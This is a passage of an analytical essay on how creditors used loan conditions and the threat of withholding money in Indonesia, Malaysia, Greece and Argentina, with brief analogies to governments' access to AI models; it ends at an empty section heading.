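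Several IMF board directors had complained in November that the conditions were too vague. After the first programme failed, some of the IMF's largest shareholders pressed for specific measures with dates, and World Bank staff in Jakarta drafted most of these measures. President Clinton telephoned Suharto on 9 January 1998 to insist that he follow the programme. Six days later Suharto signed a new programme in front of photographers while Camdessus stood over him with folded arms, an image that many Indonesians found humiliating.

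The new programme had about 50 points. In its *Memorandum of Economic and Financial Policies* (1998), the Indonesian government agreed to cancel 12 infrastructure projects, stop subsidising the state aircraft maker, and end the tax and credit privileges of the National Car, a venture involving one of President Suharto's sons. Other conditions targeted the cartels and monopolies through which Suharto's associates made money from plywood, cloves and other goods.

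Soesastro, Aswicahyono and Narjoko judge that Indonesia did not urgently need the measures on cloves, cars and aircraft to overcome the crisis. The lenders included these measures because they thought better governance would restore confidence. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, visited Suharto that month and reportedly joked that the conditions on cloves, oranges and other foods were a "recipe".

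Investors were unimpressed, and the rupiah lost 6 per cent on the day Suharto signed the January programme. It gained 18 per cent on 27 January, when the government guaranteed all bank deposits and announced a plan to restructure banks and company debts. Two days of trading are not enough to show what would have restored confidence, especially as few people believed Suharto would carry out the programme. But the evaluators also think the programme concentrated on the wrong things and should have waited two weeks for the banking plan.

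### What Indonesia carried out

Suharto reportedly told advisers he would "wage a guerrilla war against the IMF". Four days after signing, he said the car and aircraft projects would continue without state money. In February his government proposed to fix the rupiah to the dollar under a currency board, which the IMF and its main shareholders thought unworkable. On 2 March he said the reforms were incompatible with the constitution. The next day senior US officials said they would not support another payment without adequate progress.

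The evaluators' later scoring of the January conditions is surprisingly favourable:

| Condition agreed in January 1998 | IMF evaluators' verdict |
|---|---|
| End the state food agency's monopoly on sugar imports and distribution | Met on time |
| Abolish the Clove Marketing Board by June | Met on time |
| Dissolve the cement, paper and plywood cartels | Met on time |
| End the National Car's privileges | Met late |
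| End support for the aircraft projects | Met late |
| Let the central bank set its own interest rates | Not met |
| Hold the 1998/99 budget deficit to about 1 per cent of GDP | Not met |

This is hard to reconcile with what IMF staff wrote at the time. In February they told management that groups close to the president were subverting all the measures on wood, cloves, palm oil and the food agency. Timing partly explains the discrepancy. A new cabinet took office in March, persuaded Suharto that he had no alternative and began to implement the programme more fully. Legal abolition is also easier to record than a change in how people trade. For example, an official list of June 1998, published by the IMF, gives the status of the central bank's independence as "Presidential decree issued", whereas the evaluators mark the January promise of independence as unmet.

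Farmers received substantially higher prices for major crops once the government had dismantled the monopolies that bought them. But Suharto's evasion cost Indonesia IMF funding. The November programme had planned for the IMF to pay $6.1 billion by the end of March 1998, and Indonesia received only $3.1 billion.

In April 1998 the IMF agreed to a looser programme that let Indonesia's government keep costly subsidies but still required it to raise fuel prices by the end of June. The government raised them sharply in early May, and riots followed. Students had already been protesting for months, and after security forces shot four of them dead in Jakarta, the violence spread across the city. Suharto resigned on 21 May after more than three decades in power. The economy contracted by 13 per cent that year.

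### Malaysia does without

Malaysia's currency fell 29 per cent between July and September 1997, far more than Korea's over the same months. At first its finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, cut spending and kept interest rates high, much as the IMF would have asked. The prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, blamed foreign speculators and wanted higher spending and lower interest rates. On 1 September 1998 Malaysia imposed capital controls, which stopped foreign investors from taking the proceeds of share sales out of the country for a year. It then fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar, and Mahathir dismissed Anwar. Because money could not leave, the central bank could cut interest rates without causing the currency to fall again.

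Malaysia's economy shrank by about 7 per cent in 1998 and grew by about 6 per cent in 1999. Economists disagree about how much its capital controls helped. Ethan Kaplan and Dani Rodrik, in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (2001), compare Malaysia with Korea and Thailand at the point when each changed policy, and find that Malaysia recovered faster. Sceptics reply that the panic was ending everywhere by September 1998, so Malaysia would have improved without the controls.

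Malaysia could refuse mainly because it needed less. Its short-term debts to foreign banks were smaller than its reserves, while those of Thailand, Indonesia and Korea were larger. It also had officials capable of enforcing capital controls. IMF staff briefly considered such controls for Indonesia in October 1997 but dropped the idea because they thought corruption would make the controls useless. In the earlier formula, Malaysia's L, the loss from doing without the lender, was low before the crisis started.

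### Did the IMF overreach?

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, argued in *Refocusing the IMF* (1998) that the Fund was using the crisis to make changes outside its proper role. He proposed asking of any condition whether the country needs the reform to regain access to international capital, whether it is a technical matter that doesn't interfere with a sovereign government's proper decisions, and whether the IMF would demand the same of a major European country with the same policy. The demand that Korea change its labour laws does poorly on the last question, because several European countries protected jobs at least as strictly.

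Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, had negotiated the January terms with Suharto in person. His reply, *In Defense of the IMF* (1998), was that Feldstein had left out the most important question, whether a programme deals with the causes of the crisis. Fischer argued that weak banks and their close ties to governments and favoured companies had helped cause this one, and that lending without changing them would invite another.

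Fischer's argument is convincing about banks, but it does not justify much of the rest of the programme. Korea's markets stabilised after the rollover, well before most of the trade and labour reforms could take effect. Fischer's supporters can still argue that promising those reforms reassured investors. The stronger programme and the rollover came on the same day, so nobody can completely separate their effects.

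The IMF Independent Evaluation Office mostly agreed with Feldstein on the scope of the conditions and with Fischer on the need for bank reform. It advised the Fund not to pursue a long reform agenda in a crisis "just because leverage is high", even when reformers inside the government would welcome one. The IMF had already begun to change by then, starting a review of its loan conditions in 2000 under a new managing director, Horst Köhler. *Refocusing IMF Conditionality*, an article by IMF staff, describes that review and uses Indonesia's clove and plywood conditions as a conspicuous example of the old approach.

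Brazil, the third country in the evaluation, had far fewer structural conditions, which covered public finances and bank supervision and which its government wanted. Its first programme still failed in January 1999, because Brazil could not hold the exchange rate it had insisted on defending. The IMF had supported that policy reluctantly, partly because it feared that abandoning it would further unsettle markets after Russia's default. A borrower whose collapse would hurt others can therefore set some of the terms.

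### A shareholder's aims and a borrower's signature

The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the IMF works by two sets of rules. In ordinary cases it follows formal procedures, which give smaller members some protection. When something important to the United States is at stake, the United States intervenes informally, and other members tolerate this because they want it to stay involved. Informal influence leaves few documents. According to the IMF's evaluators, its board discussed Indonesia in many informal sessions without keeping minutes. The lack of a written American or Japanese demand in the Korean files is therefore weak evidence that nobody made one.

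A powerful shareholder can also help a borrower in ways the lender cannot. The IMF had no authority over the foreign banks in Korea, and the rollover succeeded because governments pressed them to take part. But when shareholders add their own aims, they raise C, the borrower's cost of complying, without making the loan more valuable. For Suharto, C was very high because the monopolies enriched his family and sustained his political support. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thinks the board's involvement may have contributed to the excessive conditions in Indonesia, and that the long list of conditions drew attention away from the banks.

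The formula from the previous section allows a government only to comply or refuse. Suharto instead signed, collected what money he could and obstructed the rest of the program. This works when a lender takes months to discover what is happening, and the IMF took four or five to find out that corruption was diverting the central bank's emergency loans. The US government would have the same difficulty with some conditions on access to AI models. It could confirm within a day that a parliament had repealed a digital tax, but if it asked a government to keep Chinese technology out of every ministry, officials could agree and then do very little.

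## How did creditors use the threat of withdrawal in Greece from 2010 to 2018?

Suharto could sign conditions and then obstruct them partly because the IMF paid in instalments months apart. Greece's creditors also paid in instalments, and Greek governments delayed meeting the conditions too. But Greece uses the euro, so its banks depended from day to day on lending that the European Central Bank (ECB) could limit. In the summer of 2015, that lending mattered more than the loans to the government.

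Greece asked for help on 23 April 2010. It had badly understated its budget deficit, investors would lend to it only at rates it could not afford, and it had to repay about €9 billion on 19 May. Three loan programmes followed.

| Programme | Lenders | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 to March 2012 | Euro area governments and the IMF | €110 billion | €73.6 billion |
| March 2012 to June 2015 | European Financial Stability Facility (a temporary euro area rescue fund) and the IMF | €172.6 billion | €153.4 billion |
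| August 2015 to August 2018 | European Stability Mechanism (ESM, the permanent rescue fund) | up to €86 billion | €61.9 billion |

The figures for the first two programmes come from *The Commission's intervention in the Greek financial crisis* (2017), a study by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The IMF took part in the talks on the 2015 programme but never lent under it.

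### Who set the conditions

Officials from the European Commission (the EU's executive), the ECB and the IMF negotiated with Greece together and became known as the troika. The Commission negotiated for the euro area governments, with advice from the ECB, while the IMF negotiated for itself. Greece therefore signed two main lists of policies, one agreed primarily with the IMF and a more detailed one agreed primarily with the Commission. The officials who visited Athens could not release any money. The euro area's finance ministers, meeting as the Eurogroup, settled the main conditions, and their deputies approved the European payments until 2015. The IMF's board voted separately. If one side refused to pay, it could also block the other's payment, because the IMF does not normally lend to a programme that is not fully financed.

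The three institutions never formalised how they would work together and kept no minutes of how they reached a common position, but the Court's auditors reconstructed some of the disagreements. The IMF wanted to impose a private-sector wage cut, and the Commission successfully resisted. When the IMF wanted to loosen job protection further, the Commission gave way and could not fully justify its change of mind to the auditors. In *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016), the IMF Independent Evaluation Office judged the troika mostly efficient at negotiating with governments. But because the Commission spoke for the finance ministers, the arrangement could expose IMF staff to political pressure before they had finished their analysis.

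Their most important disagreement was about Greece's existing debt. IMF rules allowed a loan as large as Greece's, 3,212 per cent of its quota, only if the borrower's debt was sustainable with high probability. IMF staff could not say this about Greece's debt, so the board changed the rule to allow an exception when a crisis might spread to other countries. Euro area governments had ruled out making private lenders take losses, partly because European banks held so much debt from Greece and other weak euro members. The IMF's *Greece* (2013), a staff evaluation of the 2010 programme, concluded that writing down the debt at the outset would have been better for Greece. It called the programme a "holding operation" that gave the euro area time to protect its other members.

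That delay later weakened Greece's bargaining position. Programme money repaid many private lenders in full before the rest gave up 53.5 per cent of the face value of their bonds in March 2012. In 2010 a Greek default might have brought down banks elsewhere in Europe. By 2015 official lenders held most of the debt and the euro area had a permanent rescue fund, so a default would have cost taxpayers a lot but was much less likely to start a wider panic.

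### Payments held back before 2015

The troika suspended a review in September 2011 after finding delays in the budget plan and structural reforms. Within weeks, parliament passed a property tax and another austerity bill. On 31 October the prime minister, George Papandreou, called a referendum on the next rescue. The German and French leaders told him that Greece would not receive its next €8 billion until after the vote. He dropped the referendum and resigned within days. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, replaced him at the head of a coalition.

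The creditors also used reviews to add to the terms. According to the Court of Auditors, they often recognised a condition's importance only after Greece had missed it, and then made it a prior action for the next payment. Three-quarters of the prior actions on tax administration in the 2012 programme were not in its original text. By the IMF's fifth review of the 2010 programme, one prior action had nine parts. The creditors added detail partly because earlier, vaguer promises had produced little, but the extra demands also overloaded a civil service that was already struggling to carry out the reforms.

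### What Greece needed in 2015

Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end austerity, won the election of 25 January 2015, and its leader, Alexis Tsipras, became prime minister. The creditors were still holding back about €7.2 billion from the 2012 programme until Greece completed a final review. Greece also depended on several other sources of money controlled by different bodies.

| Source of money | Who could stop it | Under what rule |
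|---|---|---|
| Remaining programme loans | The Eurogroup and the IMF's board, each for its own share | Greece had to complete a review |
| ECB loans to banks against Greek government bonds | The ECB's Governing Council | The bonds' credit rating was too low without a waiver |
| Emergency loans to banks from the Bank of Greece | The Governing Council, by a two-thirds vote | The loans must not interfere with the euro area central banks' common tasks |
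| Short-term government debt sold to Greek banks | The ECB as bank supervisor | Banks must limit their risks |

On 4 February 2015, the ECB's Governing Council, made up of its executive board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, withdrew the waiver that let banks borrow against Greek government bonds. In *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2015), the ECB explained that it could not currently "assume a successful conclusion of the programme review". Greek banks could still get emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) from the Bank of Greece, but it cost more and the Governing Council could cap it. Before the waiver was withdrawn, the new government could have spent weeks arguing with the Eurogroup while Greek banks borrowed normally. Now the banks' survival depended on an ELA cap that the Governing Council reviewed every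 week or two.

The 2012 programme was due to expire at the end of February 2015. The Eurogroup extended it to 30 June after the government agreed not to reverse earlier reforms unilaterally, but the extension brought no cash. In March the ECB told Greek banks not to buy more government debt, so the state lost its usual stopgap. The government then ordered local authorities and public bodies to lend it their cash, and in May it used its own reserves at the IMF to make most of a payment to the IMF. Neither measure could be repeated on the same scale, and no other government offered a loan large enough to replace the programme.

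Meanwhile, depositors withdrew about €42 billion, or 26 per cent of private deposits, between October 2014 and June 2015. To pay them, the banks borrowed more from the Bank of Greece, and the Governing Council kept raising the ceiling on this borrowing. The ceiling had reached about €89 billion by late June, according to press reports.

### A referendum and three weeks of closed banks

Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms late on 26 June 2015. The next day the Eurogroup refused to extend the programme beyond 30 June. On 28 June the ECB's Governing Council kept the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks at its existing level. Its statement, *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015), mentions the referendum and the end of the programme but cites no specific rule for the ceiling.

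Holding the ceiling steady was enough to close the banks, because they had been covering withdrawals by borrowing more from the Bank of Greece. Once they could borrow no more, they would soon have run out of cash, so the government closed them that day and limited withdrawals to €60 per card per day. Greeks could still pay by card at home, but they needed official approval to send money abroad.

On 30 June the programme expired and Greece missed a payment of €1.5 billion to the IMF. The IMF does not lend to members in arrears, so Greece lost another source of money. On 5 July, 61.3 per cent of voters rejected the creditors' terms. The vote made it more embarrassing for Tsipras to give in, but the banks stayed closed. The next day, according to the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015), the Governing Council left the ceiling on emergency lending unchanged and adjusted the discounts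 it applied to the banks' collateral. In practice it increased them, so the banks could borrow less against the same assets.

The state's main remaining alternative was to issue its own means of payment, which could have led to a new currency. Yanis Varoufakis, who resigned as finance minister on 6 July, has said that he proposed responding to the bank closures by issuing IOUs and writing down Greek bonds held by the ECB, but that his colleagues outvoted him. On 7 July, Tsipras instead told a Euro Summit, a meeting of the euro area's heads of government, that he would request a new programme with strict conditions.

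The leaders reached an agreement on the morning of 13 July after negotiating overnight. A draft from the finance ministers had suggested a "time-out" from the euro if the talks failed, so Tsipras knew that some creditors were prepared to see Greece leave. The Euro Summit (2015) statement required Greece to pass the first laws by 15 July "in full prior agreement with the Institutions". These laws broadened value-added tax, cut pension costs and made the statistics agency more independent. A week later, according to NDTV's summary, Greece also had to overhaul civil justice and adopt EU rules for failing banks. These measures were prior actions, which Greece had to complete before the creditors would negotiate the new loan in detail.

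Greece also had to ask for continued IMF support from March 2016. Under the ESM's rules, a borrower is expected to approach the IMF too wherever possible. The Greek government had hoped to escape this cross-conditionality.

Parliament passed the first laws on 15 July with opposition votes. On 16 July the Eurogroup approved a three-year programme in principle, and the ECB raised the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks. The EU then provided a bridge loan of €7.16 billion, which Greece used to repay the IMF and the ECB. The banks reopened on 20 July, but the last restrictions on moving money abroad remained until 2019.

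Tsipras did gain a lower target for the 2016 budget surplus before interest payments. The creditors cut it from €9 billion to 0.5 per cent of GDP, or less than €1 billion. They had good reason to do so anyway, because the economy was by then too weak for the old target. In return, Greece accepted many of the measures that voters had just rejected, as well as a new fund to sell or manage €50 billion of public assets.

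### Was the ECB applying its rules or applying pressure?

The ECB's defenders can point to its consistency. It had also withdrawn the waiver in July 2012, when a coalition friendlier to the creditors was in office, and it did so again in August 2018, when the last programme ended without a dispute. EU treaties forbid central banks to finance governments, and emergency loans are only for solvent banks with adequate collateral. If the Greek state defaulted, its banks might meet neither condition. The ECB also let emergency lending rise for almost five months while depositors were leaving, which is hard to explain if its only aim was to force the government to accept the creditors' terms.

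Critics usually begin by noting that the ECB withdrew the waiver ten days after the election, when the existing programme still had more than three weeks to run. Credit Writedowns, in *ECB ends Greek collateral waiver, ELA still available, Greek options limited* (2015), took this as a sign of "how political an organization the ECB has become", while acknowledging that the ECB had signalled the move for a month. There was also a precedent in Cyprus, where the ECB announced in March 2013 that emergency lending would stop within days unless the country had a rescue programme. The Cypriot government agreed to one before the deadline.

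The Court of Auditors tried to examine the ECB's part in the Greek programmes, but the ECB questioned the auditors' right to do so and gave them too little evidence for a finding. The ECB maintains that it supplied what the law required. The auditors did establish that the programmes never set out how far support for the banks depended on the government meeting their conditions. They could not tell whether the ECB had coordinated its February decision with the other creditors.

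I think both accounts are partly right. The waiver depended on a successful review, and the ECB had to predict whether the review would succeed while also advising one side of the negotiations. It could follow its rules and still put enormous pressure on Tsipras. Its motive matters to whether it behaved properly, but Tsipras would have faced closed banks whatever the motive.

### Why a daily supply gave the creditors more leverage

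The loans themselves gave the creditors less leverage in 2015 than in 2010. Greece's budget deficit before interest had been about 10 per cent of GDP in 2009, so without loans the government would have had to cut spending or raise taxes drastically within months. By 2013 the budget before interest was roughly in balance. A government in that position can stop paying its creditors and still pay most wages and pensions.

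Greece could not replace the emergency central-bank lending to its banks. That lending was roughly twelve times the size of the loans not yet paid out, which came to about €7.2 billion, and it supported every bank account in the country. In the p × L condition, losing the loans would have produced a serious but manageable L, whereas losing central-bank support threatened the payment system. The threat was also easy to carry out, because the Governing Council only had to stop increasing the emergency lending while demand for it was rising. It did not have to demand repayment or cut off any bank.

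A ministry that uses an AI model running on the provider's machines also depends on a daily supply, and the provider could similarly refuse extra capacity as the ministry's use grew. But fearing the loss of a model does not make a ministry need more of it, whereas depositors who fear that their banks will lose support withdraw money, which increases the support the banks need. A ministry may also find another model, while a country using the euro cannot turn to another central bank for euros.

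### What Greece delivered

Greece did much more to cut its deficit than to sell public property.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget surplus before interest, 2016 | 0.5% of GDP | 3.9% of GDP |
| Change in labour cost per unit of output, 2012–14 | About −15% | −10.9% |
| Change in public pension spending, 2010–60 | Rise of less than 2.5% of GDP | Projected fall of 1.9% of GDP |
| Privatisation receipts, 2011–15 | €50 billion | About €3 billion by mid-2015 |

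The Court of Auditors found that Greece missed its budget targets in 2010 and 2011, met them in 2012 and 2013, and missed them again in 2015. But the budget balance before interest, adjusted for the recession and one-off items, improved by more than 17 per cent of GDP between 2009 and 2015. The government made some of the results look better by delaying tax refunds and payments to suppliers. In 2010 its unpaid bills exceeded the agreed limit by about €3 billion.

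The cuts did not produce the recovery the creditors had promised. The economy shrank by more than a quarter, and unemployment peaked at 27.5 per cent, against an original forecast of 15.2. Public debt rose from about 127 per cent of GDP in 2009 to 181 per cent in 2016, mostly because GDP had fallen. The IMF's staff had at first assumed that each euro of budget tightening would reduce output by 50 cents, and later doubled that figure. The IMF's *Greece* (2017), an evaluation of the 2012 programme, acknowledges the "high cost to society".

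Pension reform shows how a government can comply without solving the original problem. Parliament passed a major reform in July 2010, and successive cuts had reduced annual pension spending by €2.5 billion by 2015. But GDP fell faster, so pension spending rose as a share of GDP to over 16 per cent in 2016, the highest in the euro area. Greek courts also overturned some of the cuts.

Greece began changing its labour laws in 2010, but IMF evaluators date the significant reforms to March 2012, when the government needed a new programme. The monthly minimum wage fell from €863 in 2010 to €684 in 2012. Some labour conditions were up to 21 months late.

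The original programme had assumed about €10 billion from privatisation. In 2011 the creditors and the government raised the figure to €50 billion, which made the debt look more sustainable. Share prices then collapsed. Few investors wanted Greek assets while the country might leave the euro, so the creditors could not find buyers by putting more pressure on the government.

The creditors also had trouble checking what Greece had done. The Commission marked a promised property tax as complete about half a year before parliament adopted it. As in Indonesia, the creditors could confirm new laws more easily than the laws' effects. For example, a new office to improve regulation opened as required, but it was short of staff and could not reject badly prepared laws.

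The IMF evaluators attributed much of the shortfall to weak support for the programme within Greece and to a civil service that could not carry it out. The ESM's evaluation, *Lessons from Financial Assistance to Greece* (Almunia, 2020), put more emphasis on the creditors' choices. It credited the programmes with "qualified success" in stabilising the economy, but criticised them for giving priority to the budget and for letting product market reforms fall behind labour market reforms. Wages therefore fell faster than prices, and the programmes left weak foundations for growth. The criticism carries some weight because Joaquín Almunia, who led the evaluation, had been economics commissioner at the European Commission, one of the institutions involved, until early 2010.

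### After August 2018

The last programme ended on 20 August 2018, but the creditors kept monitoring Greece. The Commission placed it under "enhanced surveillance", with quarterly reports, until August 2022. Greece then moved to ordinary post-programme surveillance, with reviews twice a year, which under EU rules continues until it has repaid at least 75 per cent of its European loans. The ESM also runs an early warning system to check that borrowers can repay. *EFSF/ESM Financial Assistance Evaluation Report* (Tumpel-Gugerell, 2017), an earlier evaluation for the ESM, found that such warnings could be enforced only to a limited extent.

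The creditors did keep some money they could withhold. In 2018 the Eurogroup agreed to give Greece the profits that central banks had made on Greek bonds, in half-yearly instalments, and to waive part of the interest on an earlier loan. Greece had to keep its reform promises and, until 2022, maintain a budget surplus of 3.5 per cent of GDP, not counting interest payments. In March 2019 the Eurogroup postponed the first payment, of €970 million, because Greece had not finished a law on protecting indebted homeowners from foreclosure. Parliament passed the law later that month, and the Eurogroup approved the payment in April.

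Greece nevertheless regained control over some important policies. In December 2018 parliament cancelled pension cuts that the creditors had made it pass and that were due to take effect the following January. In February 2019 the government raised the minimum wage by about 11 per cent. The creditors accepted the pension decision because Greece could still meet its surplus target.

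## Why did Argentina keep receiving loans after missing its conditions?

By the time the IMF had good reason to stop lending to Argentina, the country usually owed it so much that stopping could cause a default, possibly on the IMF's own loans. The IMF has therefore seldom had a threat as easy to make as the one Greece's creditors had in 2015, when they could force Greek banks to close with little harm to themselves. In 2018, the IMF's largest shareholders also wanted the lending to Argentina to go ahead.

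| Programme | Approved | Paid | What Argentina missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | $22 billion, after two increases | About $12 billion | Limits on the budget deficit |
| 2018–2019 | $57 billion, after one increase | $45 billion | Early monetary targets and limits on selling foreign currency |
| 2022–2024 | $44 billion | About $41 billion | Targets for reserves and the budget deficit |
| 2025 onwards | $20 billion | $14 billion by August 2025 | Targets for reserves and later the budget |

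### Waivers in the 1990s

Argentina fixed its currency to the US dollar in April 1991. Prices had been rising by 27 per cent a month, but by mid-1993 inflation had fallen below 10 per cent a year. The IMF doubted at first that the fixed rate would last, but it came to support the policy and agreed five loan arrangements with Argentina between 1991 and 2000.

The limits on the budget deficit mattered most, because a government that cannot devalue or print money freely has to keep its debt low. *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (Takagi, Cohen and colleagues, 2004), a study for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, found that Argentina missed these limits every year from 1994. The IMF kept granting waivers, loosened the limits when growth was slow, and asked for only moderate cuts when growth was fast.

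The IMF also asked for few reforms. The first three arrangements contained two binding structural conditions, on taxes and pensions, and the last two contained none. IMF staff objected, but their managers and the board overruled them. Takagi and colleagues think the omission later made it harder for the IMF to end the programme, because it could not cite a broken promise of reform as grounds.

Argentina's apparent success explains this leniency better than the size of the IMF's loans does. Its economy grew by nearly 6 per cent a year on average from 1991 to 1998, and the reforms were largely its own government's idea. Its debt to the IMF, meanwhile, fell between 1997 and 1999, and it never drew on the 1998 loan.

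### The tranche withheld in December 2001

By late 2000 Argentina was in recession and could no longer borrow from private investors on acceptable terms. The IMF had approved $7.2 billion in March 2000, and in January 2001 it raised the total to about $13.7 billion. Argentina soon exceeded its deficit limits, but the IMF still completed the next review in May. Meanwhile, the economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, announced new taxes, tariffs and a debt exchange without consulting the IMF.

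In August, Argentine officials said publicly that they had firm commitments for another $9 billion, and nobody at the IMF or in the G7 governments denied it. IMF staff concluded that refusing the money would now almost certainly cause a run on the peso, so Argentina's announcement had made a cutoff more damaging.

About a week before the IMF's board voted on more money for Argentina, the managing director called a meeting of senior staff. The optimists put the programme's chance of success at 20 to 30 per cent. Those in favour of paying argued that it would buy a few months and leave Argentina, rather than the IMF, responsible for any devaluation. A clear majority disagreed, expecting the money to leave the country and Argentina to end up deeper in debt. The managing director still recommended paying. Some of those present said the managers feared a political backlash, especially in Latin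 America, if the IMF abandoned a country that had followed its programmes for a decade. On 7 September the board approved another $8 billion and released $5 billion of it at once. Two directors abstained, which is rare.

In late November depositors withdrew more than $3.6 billion in three days, and the government limited withdrawals to $250 a week. On 5 December the IMF announced that it could not complete the next review. It withheld $1.3 billion because Argentina was likely to exceed its $6.5 billion deficit limit for 2001 by $2.6 billion. Within about a month the president had resigned, and the government had defaulted on its bonds and abandoned the fixed exchange rate. The economy shrank by 11 per cent in 2002.

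Takagi and colleagues consider the cutoff justified, but it gave the IMF almost no influence over what Argentina did next. The IMF had told the government to prepare an alternative policy but had not worked out one that it would finance. A threat to withdraw funding is useful only if the borrower can still avoid the withdrawal, and by December Argentina probably could not have met the deficit limit.

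Many of the staff and others the evaluators interviewed believed outside pressure had influenced the decisions. According to an internal IMF review in 2003, the Fund had "yielded to external political and market pressures". The IMF's managers replied that they had made every important decision on their own responsibility. The evaluators could not settle the matter because they had no automatic access to records of the managers' conversations with governments. They did conclude that the IMF based its May and September 2001 payments on "largely non-economic considerations".

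### Why a large loan weakens the lender's threat

A simple calculation shows how a lender can reach this position. Suppose a borrower owes E and the lender must decide whether to pay another tranche, T. If the lender refuses, the borrower defaults. If it pays, the borrower recovers with probability q and repays everything, but otherwise defaults on the larger debt. Assuming that the lender loses the same fraction of its money in any default, it does better by paying whenever

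q > T / (E + T)

If the borrower already owes $5 billion, lending another $5 billion is worthwhile only if the chance of recovery is above 50 per cent, but if it owes $45 billion, a 10 per cent chance is enough. The borrower can see that the lender has this reason to keep lending, so p in the p × L condition, the chance that the lender carries out its threat, falls as the debt grows.

In September 2001 Argentina owed the IMF roughly $9 billion, so lending another $5 billion to protect that money made sense only if the chance of recovery was at least about 36 per cent. The optimists at the meeting put it at no more than 30 per cent. Protecting the IMF's own money therefore didn't justify the loan, which fits the evaluators' finding about non-economic considerations. But the calculation leaves out the harm a default might do to the world economy, which worried many directors. By December Argentina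 owed about $14 billion and the next tranche was only $1.3 billion, so a 9 per cent chance would have been enough, but the IMF stopped lending because hardly anyone there still believed in the programme.

If Argentina had stopped repaying, the IMF's reserves against losses would not have covered the arrears. The evaluators found that almost nobody at the IMF had analysed this risk. They recommended "stop-loss rules", criteria set at the outset for deciding when a strategy has failed. Such rules could help because a lender is better placed to choose a stopping point before it has lent very much.

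### What full repayment bought

After the default, Argentina used its debt to the IMF as leverage. In September 2003, President Néstor Kirchner's government withheld a payment of about $2.9 billion while negotiating a new programme with the IMF. The two sides reached a deal the next day, and Argentina paid. The new loan, of about $12.5 billion over three years, was mostly meant to cover what Argentina already owed the IMF.

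On 3 January 2006 Argentina repaid its remaining debt to the IMF, about $9.5 billion, out of its central bank's reserves. High export prices had made this affordable. The repayment ended the programme reviews, and until 2016 Argentina also refused the annual economic consultation that IMF members are supposed to hold. In 2011 the IMF's board found that Argentina had breached its obligations by supplying inaccurate statistics, and in 2013 the board formally censured it. Without a loan to withhold, the IMF had few ways to press the government further.

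Early repayment removed the lender's leverage only for as long as Argentina could do without the money, and it did nothing to prevent another emergency. The government still had no reliable access to foreign bond markets, and by 2015 it had a large budget deficit, high inflation and few reserves.

### The loan of 2018

Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and reopened Argentina to foreign investors, who financed his deficits until they began to leave in early 2018. In June the IMF approved $50 billion, then the largest loan in its history, and paid $15 billion of it at once. The IMF required no prior actions and accepted Macri's refusal to restructure the debt or restrict the movement of money abroad.

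The peso kept falling, and Argentina missed its monetary targets and sold more foreign currency than it had agreed to. That autumn IMF staff gave their managers three choices: stop, at least double the loan to $100 billion, or redesign the programme. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy in the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement for Argentina* (de Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía, 2024), a background paper for the evaluation office, reports that the managers considered stopping "politically unfeasible" and contrary to the IMF's mission. They also rejected a version of the programme that would have cut the loan to about $10 billion and forced Argentina to restructure its debt. In October the board raised the loan to $57 billion and brought payments forward.

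Argentina then met most of its numerical targets, so the lender was not simply ignoring missed conditions when it made the 2019 payments. The government met its target for the budget balance before interest payments, partly through temporary measures, while inflation rose to 54 per cent and the economy shrank in both 2018 and 2019. The programme depended on investors coming back, which the conditions did not measure.

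The IMF's position grew steadily worse. When the board released $5.4 billion in July 2019, Argentina already owed the IMF about $39 billion, so under the formula a 12 per cent chance of success was enough to justify paying. The following month Macri lost a primary election by a wide margin, the peso collapsed, and the government postponed some debt payments and imposed currency controls. The IMF, which had completed four of the twelve planned reviews, made no further payments.

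*Argentina* (2021), the IMF's own evaluation, concluded that the programme had failed but that staff had followed the IMF's procedures. It acknowledged that the IMF can set off a full-blown crisis by leaving a programme, and that "decisions at each review may be constrained by these exit costs". Staff had begun working out stop-loss thresholds soon after the IMF approved the loan, much as the 2004 report had advised. But Macri's government did not agree to even the outline of a fallback plan until July 2019, when most of the money had gone.

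The 2021 evaluation did not examine political pressure, because IMF guidelines leave the study of decision-making to the independent office. De Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía report "significant political pressure" from some member governments, though they found that the IMF's managers shielded the staff from much of it. Just before the negotiations, Argentine officials met senior US Treasury officials to ask for support. Some IMF staff believed that the managers had decided in May to lend and that the justification came afterwards. De Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía found no evidence that the IMF had broken its rules for very large loans, but they thought the rules were vague enough to allow almost any judgement.

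### Lending to repay the lender

The next government, under Alberto Fernández, cancelled the rest of the 2018 loan and restructured Argentina's debts to private investors. Argentina still owed the IMF about $45 billion, mostly due in 2022 and 2023, which it could not pay. In March 2022 the IMF approved a new loan of $44 billion, mainly to cover those repayments. IMF's *Argentina* (2025), an evaluation of this programme, says the two sides agreed to it in "extremely difficult circumstances" after the 2018 programme failed.

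Refinancing weakens the lender's threat further. When the borrower uses a new tranche to repay an old one, the money returns to the lender and the total debt hardly changes. Paying therefore costs the lender little, while refusing would probably leave it with an unpaid loan. In the formula, almost any chance of recovery then justifies paying.

A severe drought cut Argentina's farm exports in 2023, and in March the IMF's board lowered the target for reserves. Argentina still missed that target and others at the end of June. In the middle of the year it used Chinese currency and a loan from a regional development bank to keep up its payments to the IMF. In August, while the economy minister, Sergio Massa, was running for president, the board waived the missed targets and paid $7.5 billion. By December Argentina was far from meeting the programme's targets. Javier Milei, who had beaten Massa,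 began cutting spending sharply, and in January 2024 the board waived the targets the previous government had missed and paid a further $4.7 billion.

In April 2025 the IMF approved another $20 billion loan to Argentina, which already owed it about $40 billion. The IMF paid $12 billion immediately, giving up much of the leverage that instalments are meant to preserve. Argentina missed the first target for reserves, but at the end of July the IMF's board granted a waiver and released another $2 billion.

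### Trump's condition

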